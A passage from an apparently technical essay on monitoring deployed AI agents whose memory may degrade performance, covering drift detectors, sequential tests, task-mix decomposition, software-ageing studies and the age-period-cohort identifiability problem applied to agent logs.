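Running an input alarm next to an error alarm helps somewhat. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines a monitor that uses only inputs with one that also uses outcomes and adjusts for mild input changes. The paper's example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If much older patients start to arrive, both monitors raise an alarm, and the diagnosis is an extreme covariate shift. If a new microbe makes children unusually ill, only the second monitor raises an alarm, and the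 diagnosis is a change in the relation between input and outcome. The pattern held in tests on medical survey data, but each test contained only one kind of shift, and in a real deployment both could happen in the same month.

The sepsis model also keeps no memory, so when patients with the same records start to have different outcomes, the cause must be outside the model. When an agent keeps notes, those notes can cause the same pair of alarms. The table shows which explanations remain possible for such an agent.

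| | Error rate steady | Error rate up |
|---|---|---|
| Requests steady | No change large enough to detect, or effects that cancel out | Harmful memory; a change in the model, harness, tools, world or scorer; harder requests that the embeddings miss |
| Requests changed | A harmless shift, or harder requests offset by useful memory | Harder requests; harmful memory; any of the other changes above; several of these at once |

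The version records can rule out some of these explanations. Suppose the error rate rises in week 20 while the requests look the same, and the records show no change to the model, prompts, tools or scorer since week 12. The rise could still come from the memory, an unlogged change in the world, or requests that have become harder in a way the embeddings do not capture, so this evidence does not establish that memory is the cause.

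An operator can check whether errors began just after a model update, because the model changes on only a few known days. This check usually doesn't work for memory, which changes with almost every task, so any rise in errors will follow some change in memory. The exception is when the operator resets the memory, which gives a single date to compare with the alarm.

When requests and errors have both changed, an operator can't tell from the alarms alone how much of the decline in performance is due to the new mix of tasks. Calculating that share requires the error rate within each kind of task.

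### When a change in workload looks like ageing

Engineers face a similar problem with conventional software. A program that runs for weeks may slow down or crash because it fails to release memory it no longer needs, which they call software ageing. Heavier use also raises memory consumption. Moura, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detection of Software Aging under Workload Shift*, tested whether an ageing detector still works when the workload changes.

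They used measurements of a database server's memory consumption, taken every five seconds at low, medium and high load, and labelled a stretch as ageing when consumption trended upwards fast enough. They trained a classifier on only the low-load data. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, was 0.9996 at low load, 0.7689 at medium load and 0.8207 at high load.

The precision, recall and accuracy that Moura and colleagues report for medium load imply that about 74% of the measurements belonged to the ageing class, so a classifier that always answered "ageing" would have had an F1 score of about 0.85. They also imply that the trained classifier wrongly flagged roughly 69% of the normal measurements. An alarm tuned on an agent's launch traffic could fail in the same way, by flagging an unfamiliar workload as decay.

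Moura and colleagues then let DDM or ADWIN trigger retraining on the latest 2,000 measurements. With ADWIN, the F1 score stayed above 0.93 in all four simulated changes of load. With DDM, it fell to 0.70 after a sudden move from low to medium load, compared with 0.81 without retraining. Retraining worked here because the researchers had a correct label, ageing or normal, for every measurement. An agent's operator has no such labels. They may know which tasks failed, but not which of those failures the memory caused.

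Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a broader alarm for systems in which several agents work together. The Agent Stability Index combines twelve measures in four groups:

$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,C + 0.25\,T + 0.25\,I + 0.20\,B$$

$C$ is the consistency of responses, $T$ is the pattern of tool use, $I$ is the coordination between agents, and $B$ is a group of measures covering reply length, new kinds of error and how often people intervene. Each runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability relative to the first 20 interactions. Rath computes the index over windows of 50 interactions and signals drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

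All of the paper's drift figures come from simulated workflows. Task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones, and drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These numbers result from how Rath built the simulation and are not evidence of how quickly real agents decline.

The index also mixes changes in the agent with changes in its work. Suppose a support system moves from password problems to billing disputes and handles them equally well. It now uses different tools, passes more cases to a specialist agent and writes longer replies. With $C = 0.9$, $T = 0.5$, $I = 0.7$ and $B = 0.8$, the index is 0.73, which is low enough to trigger an alarm if it persists. Only one of the twelve measures, the similarity of answers, explicitly compares equivalent requests. Stability can also be a fault, as when the planner kept following an outdated dietary note.

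### False alarms under repeated testing

An operator who runs a test once a week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes ($1 - 0.95^{52}$, if the tests are independent). Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, measured how often common detectors raise false alarms, using 10,000 simulated streams of 2,500 stable observations each and the default settings of a standard software library. ADWIN raised a false alarm in 0.9% of the streams, DDM in 9.2%, and KSWIN, which compares the distributions of older and newer errors, in 97%. ADWIN's figure applies only to streams of that length, because its guarantee covers each window separately and the risk of a false alarm grows as the stream gets longer.

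One remedy is a running score called an e-process, which the operator can check after every request without using up any allowance for error. The score $M$ starts at 1, and each new outcome multiplies it by a factor $e_t$. If nothing has changed, this factor must average at most 1, whatever happened before. Then, by a result known as Ville's inequality,

$$P\left(M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at any time}\right) \le \alpha$$

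For a 5% limit, the operator raises an alarm when the score reaches 20.

Farran's monitor is for models that output probabilities, but the rule also works for successes and failures. Suppose the support agent's normal error rate is 10% and the operator wants to detect a rise to 20%. Each failure multiplies the score by $0.20/0.10 = 2$, and each success by $0.80/0.90 \approx 0.89$. At the normal error rate, the average factor is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 0.89 = 1$, as the rule requires. If the error rate is 20% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 67 requests.

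A late change is harder to catch, because a long run of good results pushes the score close to zero. To solve this, Farran starts a new score at every request and takes a weighted sum of the scores, where the score that starts at request $\tau$ has weight $1/(\tau(\tau+1))$. The weights sum to 1, which preserves the 5% limit, but the low weights on later scores delay the alarm. For a change at request 1,000, the score that starts there has to reach about 20 million, which takes roughly 380 requests. An operator who watches both the inputs and the errors can set each alarm at 2.5% to keep the combined risk within 5%.

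The 5% limit depends on the baseline. If the agent's normal error rate is really 11%, the average factor is about 1.01, so the score tends to grow even when nothing has changed, and the limit no longer holds. The limit also fails if errors come in clusters, for example when a frustrated customer sends the same impossible request ten times. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends monitoring for a change in how each interaction depends on the ones before it, which allows for such patterns but requires a model of them. A simpler option is to count only one outcome per customer per day.

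## Removing the effect of a changed task mix

To calculate from the logs how much of a decline comes from a new mix of tasks, the operator needs the share of each kind of task and the success rate within it, for an early period and a late one. Suppose an agent handles two kinds of task:

| | Launch month | Month six |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 95% | 93% |
| Success on hard tasks | 70% | 64% |
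| Share of hard tasks | 20% | 50% |
| Overall success | 90% | 78.5% |

Overall success fell by 11.5 points, although it fell by only 2 points on easy tasks and 6 on hard ones. To find the part due to the mix, apply the launch success rates to the month-six mix:

$$0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 70\% = 82.5\%$$

The new mix alone would have lowered success from 90% to 82.5%, or 7.5 points. The other 4.0 points come from lower success within each kind of task. In general, if task $k$ has share $s_k$ and success rate $r_k$, and the superscripts 0 and 1 mark the early and late periods, the change in overall success is

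$$\underbrace{\sum_k (s_k^1 - s_k^0)\, r_k^0}_{\text{mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_k s_k^1 (r_k^1 - r_k^0)}_{\text{within tasks}}$$

Epidemiologists have long used this calculation to compare death rates between populations with different age distributions. Miettinen describes an adjusted rate as the overall rate a population would have had if its structure were different but the rate within each group were the same. One of his examples compares male agricultural workers with all men in the country, where a difference in age could be mistaken for a difference in risk.

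### Why there are two right answers

The operator could equally apply the month-six success rates to the launch mix, which gives 87.2%. The fall within tasks is then 2.8 points and the mix effect is 8.7 points, which also add up to 11.5.

The two splits differ by 1.2 points because the gap in success rate between easy and hard tasks grew from 25 points to 29. Moving 30% of the traffic from easy to hard therefore lowers the overall success rate by 7.5 points at the launch success rates and by 8.7 at the later ones. The agent's loss is 4.0 points on the month-six requests and would be 2.8 if the launch traffic came back. An operator deciding what to do about the agent now should usually use the 4.0 figure, which applies to the month-six requests, like the accumulation effect in the earlier table.

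A team that wants to defend its memory system could quote 2.8 without mentioning the weights behind it, so a team should report the weights with the result and ideally choose them before seeing the data. The US Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* avoids this choice by dividing the difference into additive effects with no interaction term. With two factors, this means averaging the two splits, which gives 8.1 and 3.4. The averages are easier to report, but they describe a mix with 35% hard tasks, which the agent didn't have in either month.

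The within-task figure of 4.0 points is also less certain than the overall fall of 11.5 points. With 1,000 requests in each month, the overall fall has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The within-task figure has a standard error of about 2.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 8 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the launch month, which had only 200 hard tasks.

### Reweighting individual requests

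Real requests seldom fall into two tidy classes. The same adjustment works on single requests if each launch request $x$ gets a weight equal to the density ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the distributions of requests in the early and late periods. In the example, each hard launch request counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and each easy one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. The weighted success rate at launch is again 82.5%.

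For free text, the operator can estimate the ratio by training a classifier on the embeddings to predict which month a request came from. If the training data has equal numbers of requests from both months, a request that the classifier assigns to month six with probability $\pi$ gets the weight $\pi/(1-\pi)$. A hard request in the example has $\pi \approx 0.71$, so its weight is about 2.5.

Large weights make the adjusted success rate sensitive to the outcomes of a few requests. Suppose one kind of request made up 0.5% of the traffic at launch and 10% in month six. Each launch request of that kind gets a weight of 20, and a sample of 1,000 launch requests has only five of them. Those five carry a tenth of the total weight, so one more failure among them lowers the adjusted success rate by 2 percentage points.

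Giving the classifier a full description of each request captures more of the request's difficulty, but it also makes the months easier to tell apart. If customers mention invoice dates, the classifier can identify the month almost perfectly, and hardly any launch request will look like one from month six. Removing dates and product names before computing the embeddings helps. Using broad labels instead avoids the problem but misses differences in difficulty within each label.

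### Comparing only where the requests overlap

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid extreme weights by comparing the two periods on the inputs they have in common. They define a shared distribution

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p_0(x)\,p_1(x)}{p_0(x) + p_1(x)}$$

which is high only where both periods have many requests. With equal samples, each launch request gets a weight proportional to $\pi$ and each month-six request a weight proportional to $1 - \pi$. A request typical of only one month therefore counts for almost nothing. In the example, the shared mix is about 68% easy and 32% hard, and the fall splits into three steps:

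| Success rates from | Mix of requests | Overall success | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Launch | 90.0% | |
| Launch | Shared | 87.1% | −2.9 |
| Month six | Shared | 83.8% | −3.3 |
| Month six | Month six | 78.5% | −5.3 |

The first and last changes come from the changed task mix, and the middle one is the fall within tasks. Cai and colleagues note that the split of the mix effect between its two terms can be arbitrary, so it is safer to treat them as a single mix effect of 8.2 points.

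One of their experiments shows how a missing input distorts the middle term. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, and its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The decomposition attributed about three-quarters of the drop in accuracy to the middle term, as if the relation between people's characteristics and employment had changed. But the researchers had left education out of the inputs, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. A new West Virginia model that included education reached 70% in Maryland.

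### Dividing a decline among several factors

An operator may want to separate the effects of more than two factors, such as the mix of customers, what each customer asks for, and the success rate on the same request. The effect attributed to each factor then depends on the order in which the operator changes them. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) switch the factors one at a time from their early to their late distribution, record how much performance changes at each step, and repeat this for every order. They then average each factor's effect over all the orders, which gives its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. With two factors, this method gives the 8.1 and 3.4 above.

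They tried this on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on data from the Midwest of the United States and tested on data from the South. They had deliberately removed older patients from the training data, so they knew that the age distribution had shifted. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in prediction error to age. Collecting more data on older patients then cut the gap between the regions by 36.6%.

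The method requires a correct diagram of which variables influence which, and records of all of them. Zhang, Singh and colleagues give an example in which two different causal processes produce exactly the same loss of performance but have different correct attributions, and it is impossible to tell from the data alone which process is at work.

The accumulated state cannot be treated as one more factor in the reweighting, because reweighting requires that every late value of a factor could already have occurred in the early period. No launch request ran with the month-six memory, so we cannot reweight the launch records to estimate how that memory would have affected those requests.

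### Declines that an average hides

The within-task term is an average, so some tasks may improve while others get worse. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), which tests agents whose users revise their requests, scores in most of seven task families fell as the revisions became more demanding, but scores on one set of function-calling tasks rose. To check the effect of the task mix, the paper also averages the families with equal weight, and this average still falls, from 0.497 to 0.433 and then 0.385. Operators can compute the same kind of fixed-weight average every month, as long as they also show the separate scores.

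Operators often don't know in advance which group of requests to examine. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that searches for groups with large declines in performance. The operator sets the smallest group size and the smallest decline worth acting on. SHIFT uses one part of the data to find a group with a large decline and the rest to test whether the decline is real, which guards against selecting a group that did worse only by chance. It tests separately for declines due to changed inputs and those due to changed outcomes on the same inputs. If either test detects a decline, SHIFT then looks for the few variables that could explain it.

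Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. Its accuracy dropped by 6.1% on average when they moved it from one hospital to another, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of patients at the new hospital. SHIFT's search indicated that both the number of emergency visits and its relation to the outcome had changed. This pattern can mean that a variable's definition has changed, and the two hospitals had extracted the number differently. Once the researchers corrected this difference, the changed inputs no longer caused a significant decline in any group. The same pattern could appear in an agent's logs if someone redefined a ticket category halfway through the year.

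This kind of search suits memory damage, which can be concentrated in some tasks while the average barely changes, as in the puzzle experiment. But small deployments may not have enough data for it. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each period, SHIFT detected a changed outcome confined to a single subgroup only 56% of the time.

### New kinds of request

Suppose the agent in the worked example also starts to receive refund requests, which did not exist at launch. By month six they make up 20% of the traffic and the agent completes half of them. The older kinds keep the shares and success rates they had relative to each other, so overall success is

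$$0.8 \times 78.5\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 72.8\%$$

The total fall is now 17.2 points. Measured on the older tasks alone, the change in task mix accounts for 7.5 points and lower success within each task type for 4.0. The refunds account for the remaining 5.7.

Banks face the same problem when they introduce new loan products. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes a sequence of checks for credit models whose ability to separate good borrowers from bad has declined. The analyst first rules out sampling noise, then separates products that exist in only one period, adjusts the mix of the remaining products, and finally reweights for changes in the borrowers. They attribute only the remaining decline to the model. Wang treats losses from new products as an expansion of the business, to be monitored separately, not as direct evidence that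 the model has worsened.

That last rule is too lenient for an agent with memory. The agent may complete only half of the refunds because they are hard, or because old notes about billing mislead it. If it would have completed 70% of them with its launch memory, then 4 of the 5.7 points are an accumulation effect; if it would have completed 50%, none are. The launch logs contain no refunds, so we can't use them to tell which case is true.

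The order of the checks also makes it less likely that a decline will be attributed to the model. Wang's procedure stops once the remaining decline no longer breaches the alarm threshold. With a threshold of 5 points, it would stop after the task-mix check in the original example, and nobody would investigate the 4.0-point decline within tasks.

### What is left after the adjustment

For an agent, the within-task remainder still contains several causes:

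- **Accumulated state.** *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) kept the schedule of task difficulty fixed, and accuracy still fell when the models had to work with the earlier dialogue in their prompt. In such a case the mix term is zero and the whole decline is in the remainder.
- **The outside world and the tools.** In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), performance rose as agents gathered experience, but in streams of 24 tasks it dropped at tasks 9 and 17, when the environment changed. A log would show a growing memory and a sudden loss, even though the trigger was outside the agent.
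- **The model, the harness and the scorer.** Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 job interviews that a voice-and-video agent conducted. Its scores moved considerably even between the software releases on record. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and when the stricter one joined, the raw trend flattened while the adjusted trend kept rising.
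- **Difficulty that the task labels miss.**

The reviewer problem has a remedy in the logs if graders overlap. Zhang and Esposito could estimate each reviewer's severity because one reviewer had scored every batch and the other had scored part of the same batches. Unrecorded difficulty is harder to remove, and it can imitate memory damage exactly. Suppose each label in the worked example covers both short and long requests:

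| Request | Success in both months | Share of its label at launch | Share of its label in month six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, short | 97% | 80% | 60% |
| Easy, long | 87% | 20% | 40% |
| Hard, short | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Hard, long | 40% | 25% | 40% |

These figures reproduce the original success rates, which fell from 95% to 93% on easy tasks and from 70% to 64% on hard ones. The agent's performance on each kind of request has not changed, but an operator who has only the labels "easy" and "hard" will find a 4.0-point decline within tasks and may clear the agent's memory even though it did no harm. If requests within a label get easier instead, the change can hide real damage.

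Differences of this size within one label are plausible. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested models on chains of tool calls of different lengths. The older GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time with 2 or 4 steps, but only 20% of the time with 8 and 7% with 16. At those rates, if one request in ten needed 8 steps instead of 4, the overall success rate would fall by 8 percentage points, even though the requests kept the same label.

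Adjusting for a changed task mix requires logging a measure of each request's difficulty that the agent's memory cannot influence. The number of steps the agent took is a bad choice, because an agent that follows misleading notes may need ten steps for a four-step request. The adjustment would then treat the request as a long one and remove the harm caused by the notes from the estimated accumulation effect. The length of the customer's first message is safer, as is a difficulty rating by someone who sees only the request. However, memory may also affect the requests themselves, for instance when customers ask again after a poor answer.

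Some measures combine accumulation effects with the effects of a changed task mix. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), accuracy fell by as much as 30% as the number of switches between task types in a dialogue rose. The paper attributes this both to harder tasks in dialogues with many switches and to accumulated messages drawing the model's attention away from the current message. Adjusting for the number of switches would therefore remove some of the accumulation effect along with the effect of task difficulty.

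### How software engineers dealt with changing workloads

Research on software ageing went through a similar correction in the late 1990s. In *A Methodology for Detection and Estimation of Software Aging*, Garg, van Moorsel and colleagues (1998) recorded the resources of UNIX workstations at Duke University every 15 minutes for about 53 days. They fitted a trend over time to each resource and extended it to estimate when that resource would run out. On one machine, Rossby, the estimates were 162 days for free memory and 1,024 days for swap space, the disk space a computer uses when its memory is full. They acknowledged that such estimates did not fully explain when machines failed.

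The trend did not account for how hard the machines were working. A year later, Vaidyanathan and Trivedi (1999) included workload in *Measurement-based model for estimation of resource exhaustion in operational software systems*. They grouped more recent measurements from Rossby into eight workload states, according to activity such as system calls, estimated how fast each resource was shrinking in each state, and combined the rates according to how the machine moved between states. *Modeling and Analysis of Software Aging and Rejuvenation*, by Trivedi, Vaidyanathan and Goševa-Popstojanova, gives the details.

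Swap use rose by about 119 and 92 kilobytes every ten minutes in the two states where it grew fastest, and by less than 1 kilobyte in the other six. Those two states covered about 4% of the measurements but accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the combined rate. The estimated time until swap space ran out was 454 days, compared with 2,276 days from a trend against time alone.

The shorter estimate is much less precise. The 95% interval for its growth rate corresponds to a range of about 270 to 1,770 days, because the machine was seldom in the states that mattered most. Trivedi and colleagues prefer it because machines had run out of resources much sooner than the time-only trends predicted. This is evidence that the time-only estimates were too long, but it does not confirm the 454-day figure.

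Another method is to hold the workload constant. In *Analysis of Software Aging in a Web Server*, Grottke, Li and colleagues sent a server 400 artificial requests per second for more than three weeks. Its response time still rose by 0.061 milliseconds per hour, and a heavier workload could not have caused the increase.

The operator of a live agent cannot hold its traffic constant, but can follow Vaidyanathan and Trivedi and fit a separate trend to each kind of task. Rare kinds deserve attention because they may cause most of the damage to the memory. Each trend still measures change per week, so it includes the effects of anything else that changed during those weeks.

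## Why trends in the logs cannot be divided between an agent's age and the date

An operator who runs many agents with different start dates can compare them on the same day, when some have months of memory and others have almost none. This helps separate the effect of growing memory from everything else that changed in the same weeks, but it leaves one number undetermined. Without that number, the operator cannot tell how much of a steady decline is due to memory.

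Demographers and epidemiologists call this the age-period-cohort problem. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, trace its modern form to work of the 1930s, including a 1939 study by Frost of tuberculosis deaths. Death rates could change because people grow older, because medicine improves for everyone at once, or because people born later are healthier throughout their lives. The same three kinds of change apply to agents:

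| | Meaning for an agent | Causes it can stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Age ($a$) | Weeks since the agent's start or last reset | Accumulated state |
| Period ($p$) | Calendar week | Input drift; changes to the tools, the world or a model that all agents share |
| Cohort ($c$) | Week in which the agent started | The handbook, prompts or customers it started with |

A change in scoring also counts as a period effect. Columbia Public Health's *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* lists new outcome definitions and data collection methods among the sources of period effects. Fosse and Winship treat age, period and cohort as stand-ins for causes that usually haven't been measured, so even a correct estimate of the age effect would show only that something grows with the agent's age.

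### Three explanations that fit equally well

Suppose an operator starts a new agent every week, and that failures follow a simple pattern. Over each agent's life they rise by 1.0 percentage point a week. At equal age, they are 0.4 points higher for each week later that an agent started. Three of the agents then look like this:

| | Week 0 | Week 10 | Week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that started in week 0 | 5% | 15% | 25% |
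| Agent that started in week 10 | | 9% | 19% |
| Agent that started in week 20 | | | 13% |

The usual model adds up the three effects. With straight-line trends, the expected failure rate is

$$E[Y] = \mu + \alpha a + \pi p + \gamma c$$

where $\alpha$, $\pi$ and $\gamma$ are the slopes for age, period and cohort. Until the operator resets an agent, its age and start date always add up to the current date, so $p = a + c$. Now add any number $s$ to the age slope, subtract it from the period slope and add it to the cohort slope:

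$$(\alpha + s)a + (\pi - s)p + (\gamma + s)c = \alpha a + \pi p + \gamma c + s(a + c - p)$$

The last bracket is zero, so every prediction stays the same for every value of $s$.

In the example, one week in an agent's life adds a week to both its age and the date, so $\alpha + \pi = 1.0$. Comparing agents of equal age adds a week to both the date and the start date, so $\pi + \gamma = 0.4$. These are two equations for three unknowns. Here are three of the solutions:

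| Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope | Possible story | Effect of clearing 20 weeks of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | Memory does steady harm, and later agents start with worse handbooks | −20 points |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Memory does harm, and requests get harder | −12 points |
| 0 | 1.0 | −0.6 | Requests get harder, and later agents start with better handbooks | 0 |

For the agent that started in week 10, all three solutions in the table predict 19% failures in week 20: $5 + 10 + 0 + 4$, $5 + 6 + 8 + 0$, and $5 + 0 + 20 - 6$. If the age slope is entirely due to memory, clearing the memory in that week would lower the failure rate by 10, 6 or 0 percentage points, depending on the solution. Solutions outside the table fit too. With an age slope of −0.5, a period slope of 1.5 and a cohort slope of −1.1, memory reduces every agent's failures, but each agent's failure rate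 still rises over time.

The three solutions do agree that failures fall from 25% to 13% if the operator replaces the oldest agent in week 20 with a typical new one. A replacement changes the age and the start date together, and the logs contain many comparisons between agents that differ in both. They contain no case of an operator clearing an agent's memory, which changes the age but keeps the old handbook and customers.

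### What the logs do determine

The logs determine the two sums, $\alpha + \pi$ and $\pi + \gamma$, and therefore the difference $\alpha - \gamma$, which is the slope across agents of different ages on a single day (0.6 in the example). They also determine every departure from a straight line. In *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China*, a study of who does not use the internet, Zhang and Ma (2026) likewise got the two sums and the bends in each curve from the data and had to rely on assumptions for the rest. Fosse and Winship note that forecasts are also safe as long as the trends continue, so an operator can predict next month's failure rate without knowing what causes it.

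Bends are informative because only straight-line trends are ambiguous between age and date. Adding $st$ to a curve $f(t)$ leaves its second difference, $f(t+1) - 2f(t) + f(t-1)$, unchanged. Suppose failures suddenly jump by 5 points. If the jump comes in week 25 for every agent, those that started in weeks 0, 10 and 20 are 25, 15 and 5 weeks old at the time, and the cause must be tied to the date. If the jump comes at 15 weeks old for every agent, it appears in weeks 15, 25 and 35 for the same three agents, which points to something that builds up in each agent. No choice of $s$ can turn one pattern into the other. A steady decline has no jump or bend to match to an age or a date, so the logs can't show how much of it comes from each.

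Even when a trend bends, the logs show only how much its slope changes, not the slope's value before or after. This matters for memory that helps at first and does harm later, as it did in several of the laboratory tests. Suppose memory changes the failure rate by $-2a + 0.05a^2$ points, so that failures are lowest at 20 weeks. With $s = 1$ the low point moves to 10 weeks, and with $s = 2$ memory is harmful from the start. All three versions fit the logs equally well. An operator can therefore tell from the logs that the effect of memory is bending towards harm, but not in which week they should have cleared the memory.

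The absence of a bend is even weaker evidence. Okubo (2026), in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, studies surveys that interview the same people repeatedly, where earlier interviews can change later answers. New groups join over time, much like agents with staggered starts. Okubo notes that a curve with no measurable bend may still be a steadily rising line, so it does not prove that the effect of earlier interviews has levelled off. Likewise, an operator who sees no bend with age cannot conclude that memory has stopped mattering.

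### A single agent, or a single start date

An operator with one agent can learn much less. The agent's start date is fixed, so its age and the date differ only by a constant, and the operator can estimate only the sum $\alpha + \pi$ from the logs. The agent from week 0 has failure rates of 5%, 15% and 25%, which are consistent with any age slope.

With only one agent, bends in the trend don't help separate age from date either. If the agent's failures jump in week 15, they also jump at age 15. A model fits equally well whether it attributes a curve to age or to date, however irregular the curve is. The agent with memory in the Enron test had this problem, so Al-Tawaha and colleagues needed a second agent without memory.

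Adding more agents that started on the same day only makes the estimate of the same sum more precise, because they all belong to one cohort. A snapshot across agents of different ages measures $\alpha - \gamma$, which mixes the effect of age with differences between early and late starters. Fosse and Winship warn that researchers often think a snapshot isolates the effect of age.

### Why more data does not help

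Collecting more observations does not solve this problem, because it only reduces random error. The problem occurs even in the example above, which has no noise. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* points out that it would remain even if researchers observed the whole population. Zhang and Ma had about 218,000 observations from three national surveys and still needed outside assumptions to separate the slopes.

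More data can even make a wrong conclusion more certain. *Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) studies outcomes that take years to arrive, such as mortgage defaults. A loan counts as sound until its borrower defaults, so young loans look safer than old ones even if nothing has changed. The paper proves that ADWIN and similar methods, given enough data, will detect this difference and keep only the youngest group, whose labels are the least complete. The difference is real, but it comes from age, not drift. The same can happen with support tickets. If a ticket counts as resolved until the customer reopens it, last week's tickets will look better than last month's, and a larger log will make the apparent improvement more statistically significant.

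### What a penalty or a prior adds

Statistical software will often return a single answer anyway, for example by using regularisation, which penalises large coefficients. A Bayesian prior centred on zero has much the same effect. All the solutions fit the data equally well, so the penalty or prior alone determines which one the software returns.

Matsumoto (2023), in *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis*, shows which way the choice tends to go. Ten ages and ten dates give 19 start dates, so a cohort slope extends over a wider range than an age slope of the same size and costs more. Under ridge regression, which penalises squared effects equally, the penalty on the three slopes is proportional to

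$$82.5\,\alpha^2 + 82.5\,\pi^2 + 570\,\gamma^2$$

In the running example, with the two sums kept at 1.0 and 0.4, the penalty is smallest at an age slope of about 0.58, a period slope of 0.42 and a cohort slope of −0.02. The operator would get this answer whether the true age slope was 1.0, 0.6 or 0.

Matsumoto tested three such models on artificial data with 13 combinations of rising, falling and flat trends. In the table, a success means that the error in the slopes was below 0.04, where the true slopes were 0.1 in size.

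| Model | No cohort slope (4 cases) | Cohort slope, and at least one other slope zero (5 cases) | All three slopes present (4 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random effects | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge regression | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walk | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Random effects and ridge regression succeeded only where the true cohort slope was zero, the value they are biased towards. The random-walk model, which penalises jumps between neighbouring groups, succeeded 10 times out of 13, but Matsumoto had added a zigzag to every sloping effect and left the flat effects perfectly smooth, so the model could use the zigzags to tell which effects sloped. Matsumoto acknowledges that small irregularities would provide few clues. An agent's memory could do steady harm without any zigzag, which would leave the model without this clue.

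All three models failed when the slopes cancelled out completely. Gelman (2008), in *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses*, gives an example from American politics. Suppose the country becomes 1% more Democratic each year, each person becomes 1% more Republican with each year of age, and each cohort is 1% more Republican than the one born a year earlier. The three trends add up to zero, so no data could reveal them. Gelman finds this combination politically implausible and concludes that some constraints are more sensible than others, though the data cannot be used to choose between them. He also notes that rewriting a model in different parameters while keeping the same form of prior can change a Bayesian answer.

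Cancellation is more plausible for agents, because operators work towards it. Suppose a team adjusts each new agent until it reaches the same success rate on current requests as earlier agents did at launch. If requests are getting harder by 1 point a week, each agent has to be 1 point better than one launched a week earlier, so the period and cohort slopes cancel. A prior that pulls the cohort slope towards zero is then wrong when the team succeeds, because the true slope is 1 point a week.

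Multilevel models, a common choice for data from many groups, impose a similar constraint that is easy to miss. Luo and Hodges (2019), in *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models*, prove that treating one of the three effects as random, that is, as draws from a distribution around zero, forces its slope to zero. With two random effects, the constraint depends on how those effects curve and is hard to state. They fitted six versions of the model to 54,674 Americans' answers about their happiness. When the cohort effect was random, happiness rose with age until about 30, stayed level until about 55 and then rose again. When it was fixed, happiness rose, levelled off and declined in later life. An analyst of agent logs who lets the software treat start dates as random could likewise change the apparent effect of memory.

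### False cycles from unequal intervals

Some bends become unreliable when the analyst groups age and date into intervals of different lengths. Health agencies, for example, often publish deaths by single calendar year and five-year age group. Gascoigne and Smith (2021) show in *Using smoothing splines to resolve the curvature identifiability problem in age-period-cohort models* that, with such data, adding any pattern that repeats every five years to the period effect and subtracting it from the cohort effect leaves the fit unchanged. The data still determine the bends in the age curve, but not those in the period and cohort curves. Gascoigne and Smith also fitted a standard model to simulated data of this kind, and the period curve showed a regular cycle that was purely an artefact.

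The proposed remedy, penalising wiggly curves, removes the false cycle but cannot show whether a real cycle belongs to the date or the start date, since both versions fit equally well. The alternative is to use equal intervals for age and date, which can lose a lot of detail. With three-year periods and five-year age groups, the shortest common interval is 15 years. An operator whose logs have exact times can avoid the false cycle by using weeks for both.

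A regular launch schedule can make the effects of age and date indistinguishable. Suppose the operator starts new agents only every fourth week, and the failure rate is 2 points higher in every fourth week. The cause could be month-end invoices, which follow the calendar, or a routine that condenses each agent's notes every four weeks after its start. All the agents run this routine in the same weeks, so the logs would be identical under either explanation.

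Okubo works out how much such a schedule leaves undetermined. If groups join in consecutive periods and the last one stays long enough, only the level and the straight-line trend remain unknown. One Japanese survey instead added groups at waves 1, 5 and 13, at gaps of four and eight waves, and followed them to wave 19. Although this gives 41 group averages for 39 unknowns, four quantities remain undetermined: one slope and three repeating patterns.

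### Whether cohorts are the wrong concept

Some sociologists reject the additive model. In *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations*, Luo and Hodges call it a conceptual error to treat cohort as a separate effect added to those of age and period. A person's age cannot change while the date and birth year stay fixed, so they consider an age slope "with the others held constant" meaningless. They follow the demographer Norman Ryder, who argued in 1965 that cohorts differ because events affect people of different ages differently and have lasting effects. On this view, a cohort effect is an interaction between age and period, and a model with age, period and their interaction has a unique solution.

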